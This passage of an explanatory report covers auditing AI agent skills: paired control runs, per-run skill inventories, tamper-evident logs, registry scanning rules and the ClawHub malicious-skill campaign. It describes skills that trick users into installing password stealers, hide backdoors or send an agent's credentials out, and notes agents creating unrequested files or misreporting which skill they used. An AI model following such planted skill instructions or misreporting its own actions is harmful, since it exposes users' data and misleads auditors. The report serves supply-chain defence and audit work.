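Most of the skills ran only once, with no control run of the same task without the skill, so Pandey and colleagues describe a recorded action as "co-occurrent" with the skill rather than attributing it to the skill. They ignored any program or tool that appeared for at least half of the listings, assuming the agent uses it anyway. This filter can miss things the agent does without the skill, but only for certain tasks. In a smaller group with control runs, the agent used a shell and read environment variables in every control run, so neither action is evidence about those skills.

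This also makes the one-in-twelve figure doubtful. The study counts 518 listings that used a shell, 518 that read environment variables, and 518 whose files a different model had analysed. Pandey and colleagues don't state whether these are the same listings. If they are, the figure may reflect how one batch ran rather than which skills use a shell. Other logs show package managers or installers running for 1,105 listings, and an agent would normally need a command to start one. It is safer to use the figure to illustrate how little one session covers than to measure how often skills use a shell.

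A control run is simple to set up. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) and *TRUSS* (2026), which describe systems for improving and generating skills, both run the same task with and without the skill and keep the agent's configuration the same. One pair of runs isn't enough, because an agent can act differently on two attempts at the same task. Testers can repeat both kinds of run and calculate, for an action a,

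difference(a) = share of runs with the skill that include a − share of runs without it that include a

Suppose they give the agent the same table ten times with csv-report and ten times without it. The agent uses Python in all ten runs with the skill and in nine without it, a difference in rate of 0.1, which could easily be chance. It contacts the column-code page in six runs with the skill and in none without it, a difference of 0.6. That is good evidence that the skill leads the agent to the page, though it doesn't show which instruction is responsible.

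Control runs can also reveal effects that test scores don't show. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without a skill on 49 software tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average pass rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, but their program found 696 differences in behaviour between the paired runs and applied 522 labels for particular kinds of influence. Some of these influences were harmful, such as copying a version number from the skill's template into a project where it didn't work, or creating files that nobody had asked for. They ran each task only once with the skill and once without, so some of the 696 differences may be random variation. For that reason, they call the comparison descriptive rather than causal.

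An agent's answer about which skill it used is a claim, like the author's description in the front matter, and a poor substitute for a record of the run. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) describes an audit that saves the agent's decision before asking about skills, and stores the two answers separately. The audit also asks about skills in runs without one, and records whether the agent names one anyway.

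### A record of a real run

Tests end when the user installs the skill, but the user's files and requests may then lead the agent to take actions that no tester saw. *Harnessing Agent Skills* proposes an inventory of each run, called a Runtime Skill Bill of Materials. It lists the skills that the client showed to the model, selected, activated or excluded, with their sources and versions. It also links each permission decision to the action it allowed, and records when one skill loaded another.

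A record for csv-report might look like this, with invented values:

```yaml
run: 2026-11-12-0417
client: Claude Code 2.1.305
model: Claude Opus 5.5
request: Summarise sales.csv
skills:
  - name: csv-report
    folderHash: c6624b…
    status: activated by the model
  - name: house-style
    folderHash: 5d10aa…
    status: activated after csv-report
  - name: pdf-forms
    folderHash: e83b07…
    status: shown, not selected
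  - name: deploy-site
    folderHash: 20c9f4…
    status: installed, excluded (only a person may start it)
actions:
  - installed pandas 2.2.3 (user approved)
  - ran scripts/report.py (pre-approved)
  - sent 412 bytes to the column-code page (user approved)
  - wrote report.md (user approved)
```

The first hash is the most important entry for the security team, because the version it approved in March had the hash 91f3e0…. If the log is accurate, each entry supports some conclusions better than others:

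| Entry | What it proves | What it suggests | What it omits |
| - | - | - | - |
| Hash of csv-report | The client loaded the June files, not the approved ones | The agent had the instruction to send sample rows | What changed between the versions |
| csv-report activated | The model received the full instructions | The agent followed them | Which steps it followed or skipped |
| house-style activated after csv-report | The order in which the two skills loaded | csv-report called it | Whether the agent would have loaded it anyway |
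| pandas installed | The version, and that the user approved | The skill asked for it | The package's hash and its own dependencies |
| 412 bytes sent | Data left the machine for that address | The data included sample rows | The contents, and what the recipient did with them |

The record doesn't establish that csv-report caused any of these actions. *Harnessing Agent Skills* also distinguishes an association from a causal contribution. A client can't rerun every real task without the skill, and repeating a payment or an email just to get a control would be harmful. But the record can identify the skill versions, model and request that a tester needs for repeated runs in a sandbox.

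None of the eight systems compared in *Harnessing Agent Skills* is known to produce the whole record. Based on their documentation, the paper found that three could link a skill's use to permission decisions and results. GitHub Copilot CLI keeps the events needed for this. Claude Code and Codex can do it if someone configures their logging, but the event records cited in the paper include the skill's name and not its revision. For csv-report, an auditor couldn't tell from such a log whether the agent had used the approved March files or the altered June files. Copilot CLI keeps the skill text it loaded, so an auditor could compare that text with the approved copy.

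A client can store the inventory as a file at the end of each run, or an auditor can assemble it later from separate logs. Assembling it later saves work when nobody needs the record, but it fails if one log is missing or if the logs use different identifiers for the same run.

### Skills that agents write and revise

Records are harder to keep when the agent changes its own skills. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill collections that change as agents gain experience. In a typical system, the agent finishes some tasks, proposes a change based on what happened, and tests it before saving it for later runs. Li names ten kinds of edit: add, refine, merge, split, prune, distil, abstract, compose, rewrite and rerank.

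Each edit needs its own entry in a change log, because a record that csv-report "changed in November" could cover dozens of versions. For a refinement, the entry should contain the skill's hashes before and after the change, the run that prompted it, the test results and the name of whoever approved it. For a merge, the entry should also show which earlier skill each instruction came from, so that somebody who finds a harmful instruction knows which skill to check. For a deletion, the log should also preserve the deleted text, because an auditor can't explain earlier runs without it.

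A log based on file hashes can miss two kinds of edit. Reranking changes which skill the agent is likely to find first, and can do so without altering any skill's text. Distillation trains a skill's procedure into the model. Deleting the skill's folder afterwards wouldn't remove the procedure from the model, so the log must also identify the model version.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* tested Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, and found that its change log accurately recorded the hashes before and after each revision, but not which proposal or approval had led to it. The researchers' test program had to supply that link. When the agent proposed rewriting a whole skill, the preview on the approval screen failed in the same way for valid and malformed text, yet approving a valid rewrite still applied it. A log entry marked "approved" could therefore refer to text that the person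 approving it never saw, so the log should also keep what the approval screen displayed.

The evidence for a change can be weak even when the log is complete. SelfEvoSkill revises a skill by comparing a run that used it with one that didn't. If the run without the skill is too incoherent to be a useful reference, SelfEvoSkill copies nothing from it into the skill. A log entry should include both runs so that a reviewer can judge whether the comparison supported the edit.

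### Who can alter the log

An agent works with the user's access, so it and any script it runs can usually edit a log stored among the user's files. A malicious skill could delete the line about the 412 bytes. Even an honest agent might remove old logs if a user asked it to free disk space.

The sandbox tools avoid this by recording from outside the agent. SkillDetonate takes its evidence from the operating system. TRUSS makes the agent send every request through a controlled set of functions. Blocked requests stay in the trace, so the tester can see what the skill led the agent to attempt. For real runs, the client can send each log entry to another machine, where the agent can add entries but not change them.

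A log can also make changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a hash-chained log, editing one entry changes every hash after it. Auditors can detect the edit only if somebody else has a copy of a later hash, since a person who controls the whole log could recalculate the rest. They also can't use the hashes to detect an action that the client never logged, such as a network connection that `report.py` opened itself.

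### Privacy and storage

A more detailed record can do more damage if it leaks. A trace as full as RSA's would include the user's conversation, any passwords that appeared in a command's output, and any parts of `sales.csv` that a tool returned to the agent. The log might hold hundreds of rows from that file, even though the column-code page received three.

Storing hashes and sizes instead of contents reduces this risk but leaves the auditor with less evidence. The record above shows that 412 bytes went to the column-code page, but the auditor can't confirm that they were sample rows. If the log included a hash of the transmission, the auditor could test that guess by hashing the first three rows in the same format. However, somebody else could recover a short, predictable value, such as a phone number, from its hash by trying every possibility. A company could encrypt the full contents,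 restrict who may open them and delete them after a set period, while keeping the shorter record for longer.

Skill text takes up little space if the company saves one copy of each version and refers to it by hash. Tool results take up much more, because every run produces new ones. The company also has to keep the permission rules that applied at the time, or it won't be able to explain later why the client allowed an action. *Harnessing Agent Skills* treats collecting and linking all these records as a real burden, and warns that an incomplete record can give false assurance. If logging was off for an hour, the log should mark the gap so that nobody concludes from the missing entries that no skill ran.

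## Who checks skills, and under what rules

A company that keeps good run records still relies on other people for most of the metadata in them. An author writes the front matter, a registry lists the skill, a client maker decides which fields have any effect, an employer may set rules for its staff, and a user installs the skill. These parties differ in how well they can check each item.

| Item | Who can best check it | How |
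| - | - | - |
| Publisher | Registry | Ties the listing to an account |
| Version and files | Registry, or anyone with a trusted earlier hash | Compares hashes |
| Dependencies | Registry or employer | Scans the folder and looks up each package |
| Compatibility | Client maker or employer | Tests the skill in one client with one model |
| Permissions | Client maker | Blocks actions outside the limits |
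| Run record | Employer | Collects the logs that the client produces |

Authors lose little when they get a field wrong. If csv-report leaks customers' data, the employer has to deal with the leak, while northfield-data at worst loses its listing. Registries also accept only limited responsibility. OpenClaw, which runs the registry ClawHub for its client, states in *Moderation and Account Safety* that ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's skills. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* leaves it to users to trust the publisher and read the skill before installing it. The last check therefore falls to users, who have the least time and often the least expertise.

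### The ClawHub case

In early February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classed 341 (12 per cent) as malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, according to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026).

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command that downloaded a program for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many of the skills were advertised as tools for wallet tracking, YouTube summaries or automatic updates, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool.

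The other six skills used different methods. Two hid a backdoor about 180 lines into a working program, and an ordinary search triggered it. A third posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

Koi sells security software and benefits from alarm, but it published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check them. Its totals for the campaign's categories add up to 345 rather than 335, which doesn't affect the main finding. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. That is a smaller share, just under 8 per cent, although the 824 may include skills ClawHub had already removed.

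The first changes came quickly, though the accounts of them are second-hand. Secure Blink's *OpenClaw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills in major supply chain attack* dates a new feature for reporting skills to 2 or 3 February. According to *Skill Verification*, on the unofficial documentation site ClawDocs, ClawHub scans every upload with the malware-checking service VirusTotal and rescans active skills daily. OpenClaw Lab, another unofficial site, lists two more rules from an earlier stage of the registry. A publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old, and ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it.

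A one-week wait is a weak barrier. The attacker in the skills.sh campaign created a GitHub organisation and waited nine days before adding the harmful guide.

### What three registries require

The table compares ClawHub's rules as of November 2026 with rules from skills.sh and SkillsMP pages that were online between February and June.

| | ClawHub | skills.sh | SkillsMP |
| - | - | - | - |
| Publisher identity | An account with the right to publish under the chosen owner name | Control of the source repository, usually on GitHub | Control of a GitHub repository |
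| Scanning | Before release, on the exact files submitted | After the first installation, and again when the files change | Basic quality checks, no malware scan |
| Version history | Numbered releases | Current files and their hash | Follows GitHub |
| Reporting | A button on each skill's page | Vercel's security disclosure process | No procedure in its FAQ |
| Removal | Hides, revokes or deletes listings and can ban publishers | Hides flagged skills from search, and excludes those that fail every partner audit | No procedure in its FAQ |

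ClawHub has the strictest rules of the three. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays out of search and can't be downloaded until automated checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. The exceptions are some skills that ClawHub fetches from GitHub, which users can choose to install before the scan finishes.

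ClawHub also assigns the next version number when an author publishes changed files, unless the author picks one. The May edit to csv-report would have received a new release number even if its front matter still had "1.2". But changing a skill's categories or topics also creates a new version, so a higher number doesn't always mean the files are different. Authors can't use topics such as "verified", "trusted" or "audited", which would look like the registry's own judgement.

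ClawHub's most useful check for an auditor compares a skill's metadata with its contents. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes a review of whether the name, summary, declared permissions and files are consistent. In April 2026, for example, ClawHub (2026) marked a skill as suspicious because its instructions covered publishing and social media posts, while its metadata listed no required tools or credentials. A language model reached this verdict with medium confidence, so it was a reason to question the publisher but did not prove malice.

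OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans metadata that hides what a listing needs to run. A publisher who makes a false declaration can therefore lose the listing or the account. This gives publishers an incentive to be accurate, which the skill format itself doesn't provide.

Vercel describes skills.sh as "a leaderboard, not a registry", because authors keep their skills in their own repositories. A skill appears there after somebody installs it with Vercel's tool. Claude then reviews the text files in its folder, and again when the folder's hash changes. Vercel tested this process with a malicious skill of its own and Claude flagged it, but one test is little evidence of how often the reviews succeed.

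Vercel's *API Reference* lists five separate security companies that also audit the skills. The audits start only after a skill's first installation, with a delay of a few minutes, so the first user can't see any results. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the directory excludes a skill only if it fails every partner's audit. A skill that fails four out of five can stay, although Vercel hides skills flagged as malicious from search and shows a warning to anyone who opens their pages directly.

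Vercel's reviewer looks for things a user couldn't understand by reading the skill, such as disguised code or an unexplained command that downloads and runs a program. The guide in the altered Paperclip skills explained its command as a normal part of setup, which may be part of the reason the skills were still listed three weeks after the attacker changed them.

SkillsMP does the least checking. It collects skills from GitHub every day and requires at least two GitHub stars, which two accounts can supply. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody has tested the skills and that the site doesn't scan for malware "(yet)". This may have been out of date by June 2026, when the page still put the collection at a little over 200,000 skills but the site listed more than 1.6 million.

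### Why removal doesn't reach installed copies

When a registry removes a skill, it stops new downloads. A folder the user has already downloaded stays on their machine, as the cloned Paperclip skills did, and the client continues to load it.

OpenClaw's client offers more protection than most, but mainly at installation. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the client blocks users from installing or updating to a community release that ClawHub has marked as malicious. It skips this check for official publishers, so an intruder who took over an official account would have one fewer check to get past. Users have to run a separate uninstall command to remove a copy that is already installed.

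A user can also run a `verify` command, which fetches ClawHub's verdict on the installed version and returns an error if the verdict is a failure. A company could schedule it to run every morning on every machine. This would come close to a recall system, but only for problems ClawHub has already found, because the command reads the stored scan and doesn't start a new one.

Koi's tool, Clawdex, compares installed skills with Koi's list of malicious ones. Clawdex is itself a skill, so users must trust one more skill to check the others. By mid-February, Koi had found malicious skills on ClawHub that posed as security scanners.

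An automatic recall would need several parts working together:

1. The registry publishes a signed list of revoked releases, identified by folder hash because so many skills share a name.
2. The client downloads the list regularly and checks it before loading a skill, not just before installing one.
3. The client disables a revoked skill but keeps the folder, since an investigator will need it.
4. The client warns about other installed skills that call the revoked one.
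5. The registry explains what the skill could have taken, so that users know which passwords to change.

Downloading the whole recall list is better for privacy than sending the registry a hash for each installed skill, which would reveal what a company uses. The client also needs a rule for when it can't download the list. If it loads skills anyway, an attacker can delay a recall by blocking the connection. If it refuses to load them, a network failure stops any work that depends on skills.

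An attacker can also easily evade the list by changing one character and publishing the skill again, because the list identifies skills by their hashes. Revoking everything from a publisher would catch more copies, but it would also disable that publisher's harmless skills.

A mistaken recall could stop legitimate work at thousands of companies. ClawHub already lifts holds when it confirms a false alarm, and banned publishers can appeal. A recall system would need faster versions of both safeguards. Even with them, a recall couldn't recover data that a skill had already sent out. skills.sh would also have trouble with the fifth step, reaching the people affected, because it collects installation counts anonymously.

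An employer can solve part of this within its own network. OpenClaw lets an administrator set a policy that blocks particular installations, and the client's "force" options don't override a block. JFrog's *Skills repositories* describes a private registry, still in beta, where staff can install skills hosted by their company. The employer then decides which releases are available and knows whom to contact about a bad one, but it also has to review the releases itself.

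### The OWASP list

OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10 lists common security risks in skills and recommends remedies. OWASP can't compel anyone to follow the list, and few skills have the dependency hashes that the list recommends in its supply chain entry.

OpenClaw uses the list to guide ClawHub's risk analysis. The analysis checks for risks such as leaked credentials, unsafe command execution, text planted in an agent's memory, and excessive agency, meaning more freedom to act than the task requires. It also checks for prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads tricks the model into following an attacker's instructions.

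The main objection is that remedies for excessive access depend on a permission manifest. A client can't restrict a skill to the websites it needs unless someone has listed them, and an auditor can't tell whether access is excessive without a statement of what is normal. Most skills don't have an `allowed-tools` line, and that line only removes permission prompts.

This objection doesn't apply to the whole list. A registry doesn't need a manifest to scan a skill, and an installer doesn't need one to check a package's hash. A client can also start from a strict default, such as no network access, and ask the user about each exception. ClawHub uses the skill's stated purpose in place of a manifest, which works for skills that declare nothing but makes the decision depend on how a scanner interprets the skill. A strict default is more reliable but interrupts users more often.

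### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, comes closest to requiring an inventory of a skill's dependencies. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of software and connected devices must draw up a machine-readable software bill of materials. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

The Act doesn't mention agent skills, so how far it covers them depends on how authorities and courts apply its general definitions. It covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a company that sold csv-report would probably have to comply, while a hobbyist who gave it away probably would not. The Act defines software as computer code, which fits `report.py` better than the prose in SKILL.md. It might not cover a skill made only of instructions, even though those instructions can lead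 an agent to install packages and send data.

A client maker that bundles skills with a commercial product would have a stronger reason to list them as components. The duty to list components less clearly covers skills that users later install from a registry.

The inventory has to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". For `csv-report`, that means `pandas` and perhaps `house-style`, but not `numpy`, `six` or the formatting program that `house-style` brings in. For `windows-95-web-designer`, a list of three skills out of its 1,938 components could be enough. Manufacturers don't have to publish the inventory, so an outside auditor may never see it.

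Article 12 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

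A skill could come under this duty as part of a larger system. Using csv-report to summarise sales figures wouldn't make an agent high-risk, but using it to rank job applicants could. The Act doesn't require logs to include skill names or hashes, but it does require them to record events that help identify risks. A company could reasonably conclude that this means recording the skill's version, since the March and June copies of csv-report treat personal data differently.

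Official guidance in Britain and the United States is less specific. In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Under the code, developers should secure their supply chains and operators should log system and user actions, but it predates the skill format. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, but this request creates no duties.

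None of these documents requires a skill to have an author, a version or a permission list. For now, registries' own rules are the most specific, but an author who dislikes ClawHub's rules can publish on GitHub instead.

### Whether metadata should be compulsory

A registry could refuse any skill that lacks a version, a dependency list or a permission manifest. Audit tools would then have declarations to work from, and omissions would be easier to penalise because authors could no longer say the field was optional.

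Compulsory fields would mainly burden honest small authors. Many skills are a page of advice written by one person, who may not know which packages `pandas` depends on. A criminal can fill in one plausible form and submit it hundreds of times. The fields would hardly have slowed the ClawHub campaign, which included dozens of skills whose names differed only in a random ending, such as `auto-updater-161ks`. This pattern suggests that a program published them.

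Skill authors may also fill in fields just to pass the check. GitHub's *gh skill publish* describes a tool that, like `skills-ref`, checks whether the front matter is well formed but not whether it is true. If a registry checked only the form of a permission manifest, authors could request every permission, as they can under Tank's scoring, and a client that enforced the manifest would then grant them all.

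The case for requiring metadata is strongest where a program can generate it. A registry can compute the hash, number the release, list the files and identify the publisher's account without the author's input. It can also draft a dependency list for the author to correct. Similarly, ClawHub already has a language model choose a category for plugins, another kind of OpenClaw add-on, when the author leaves it out. A drafted list would contain errors, and some authors would confirm it without reading it, so the registry should label each entry as detected by a scanner or stated by the author.

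Permissions need more care, because only the author knows what a skill is meant to do. A registry could ask authors to declare permissions only when a skill contains scripts, uses credentials or sends data out, which would exempt a skill that only gives writing advice. For csv-report, the author would have to state what the skill sends and to whom. This would take a few minutes, and if the author later updated the declaration, the registry could show the change to existing users.
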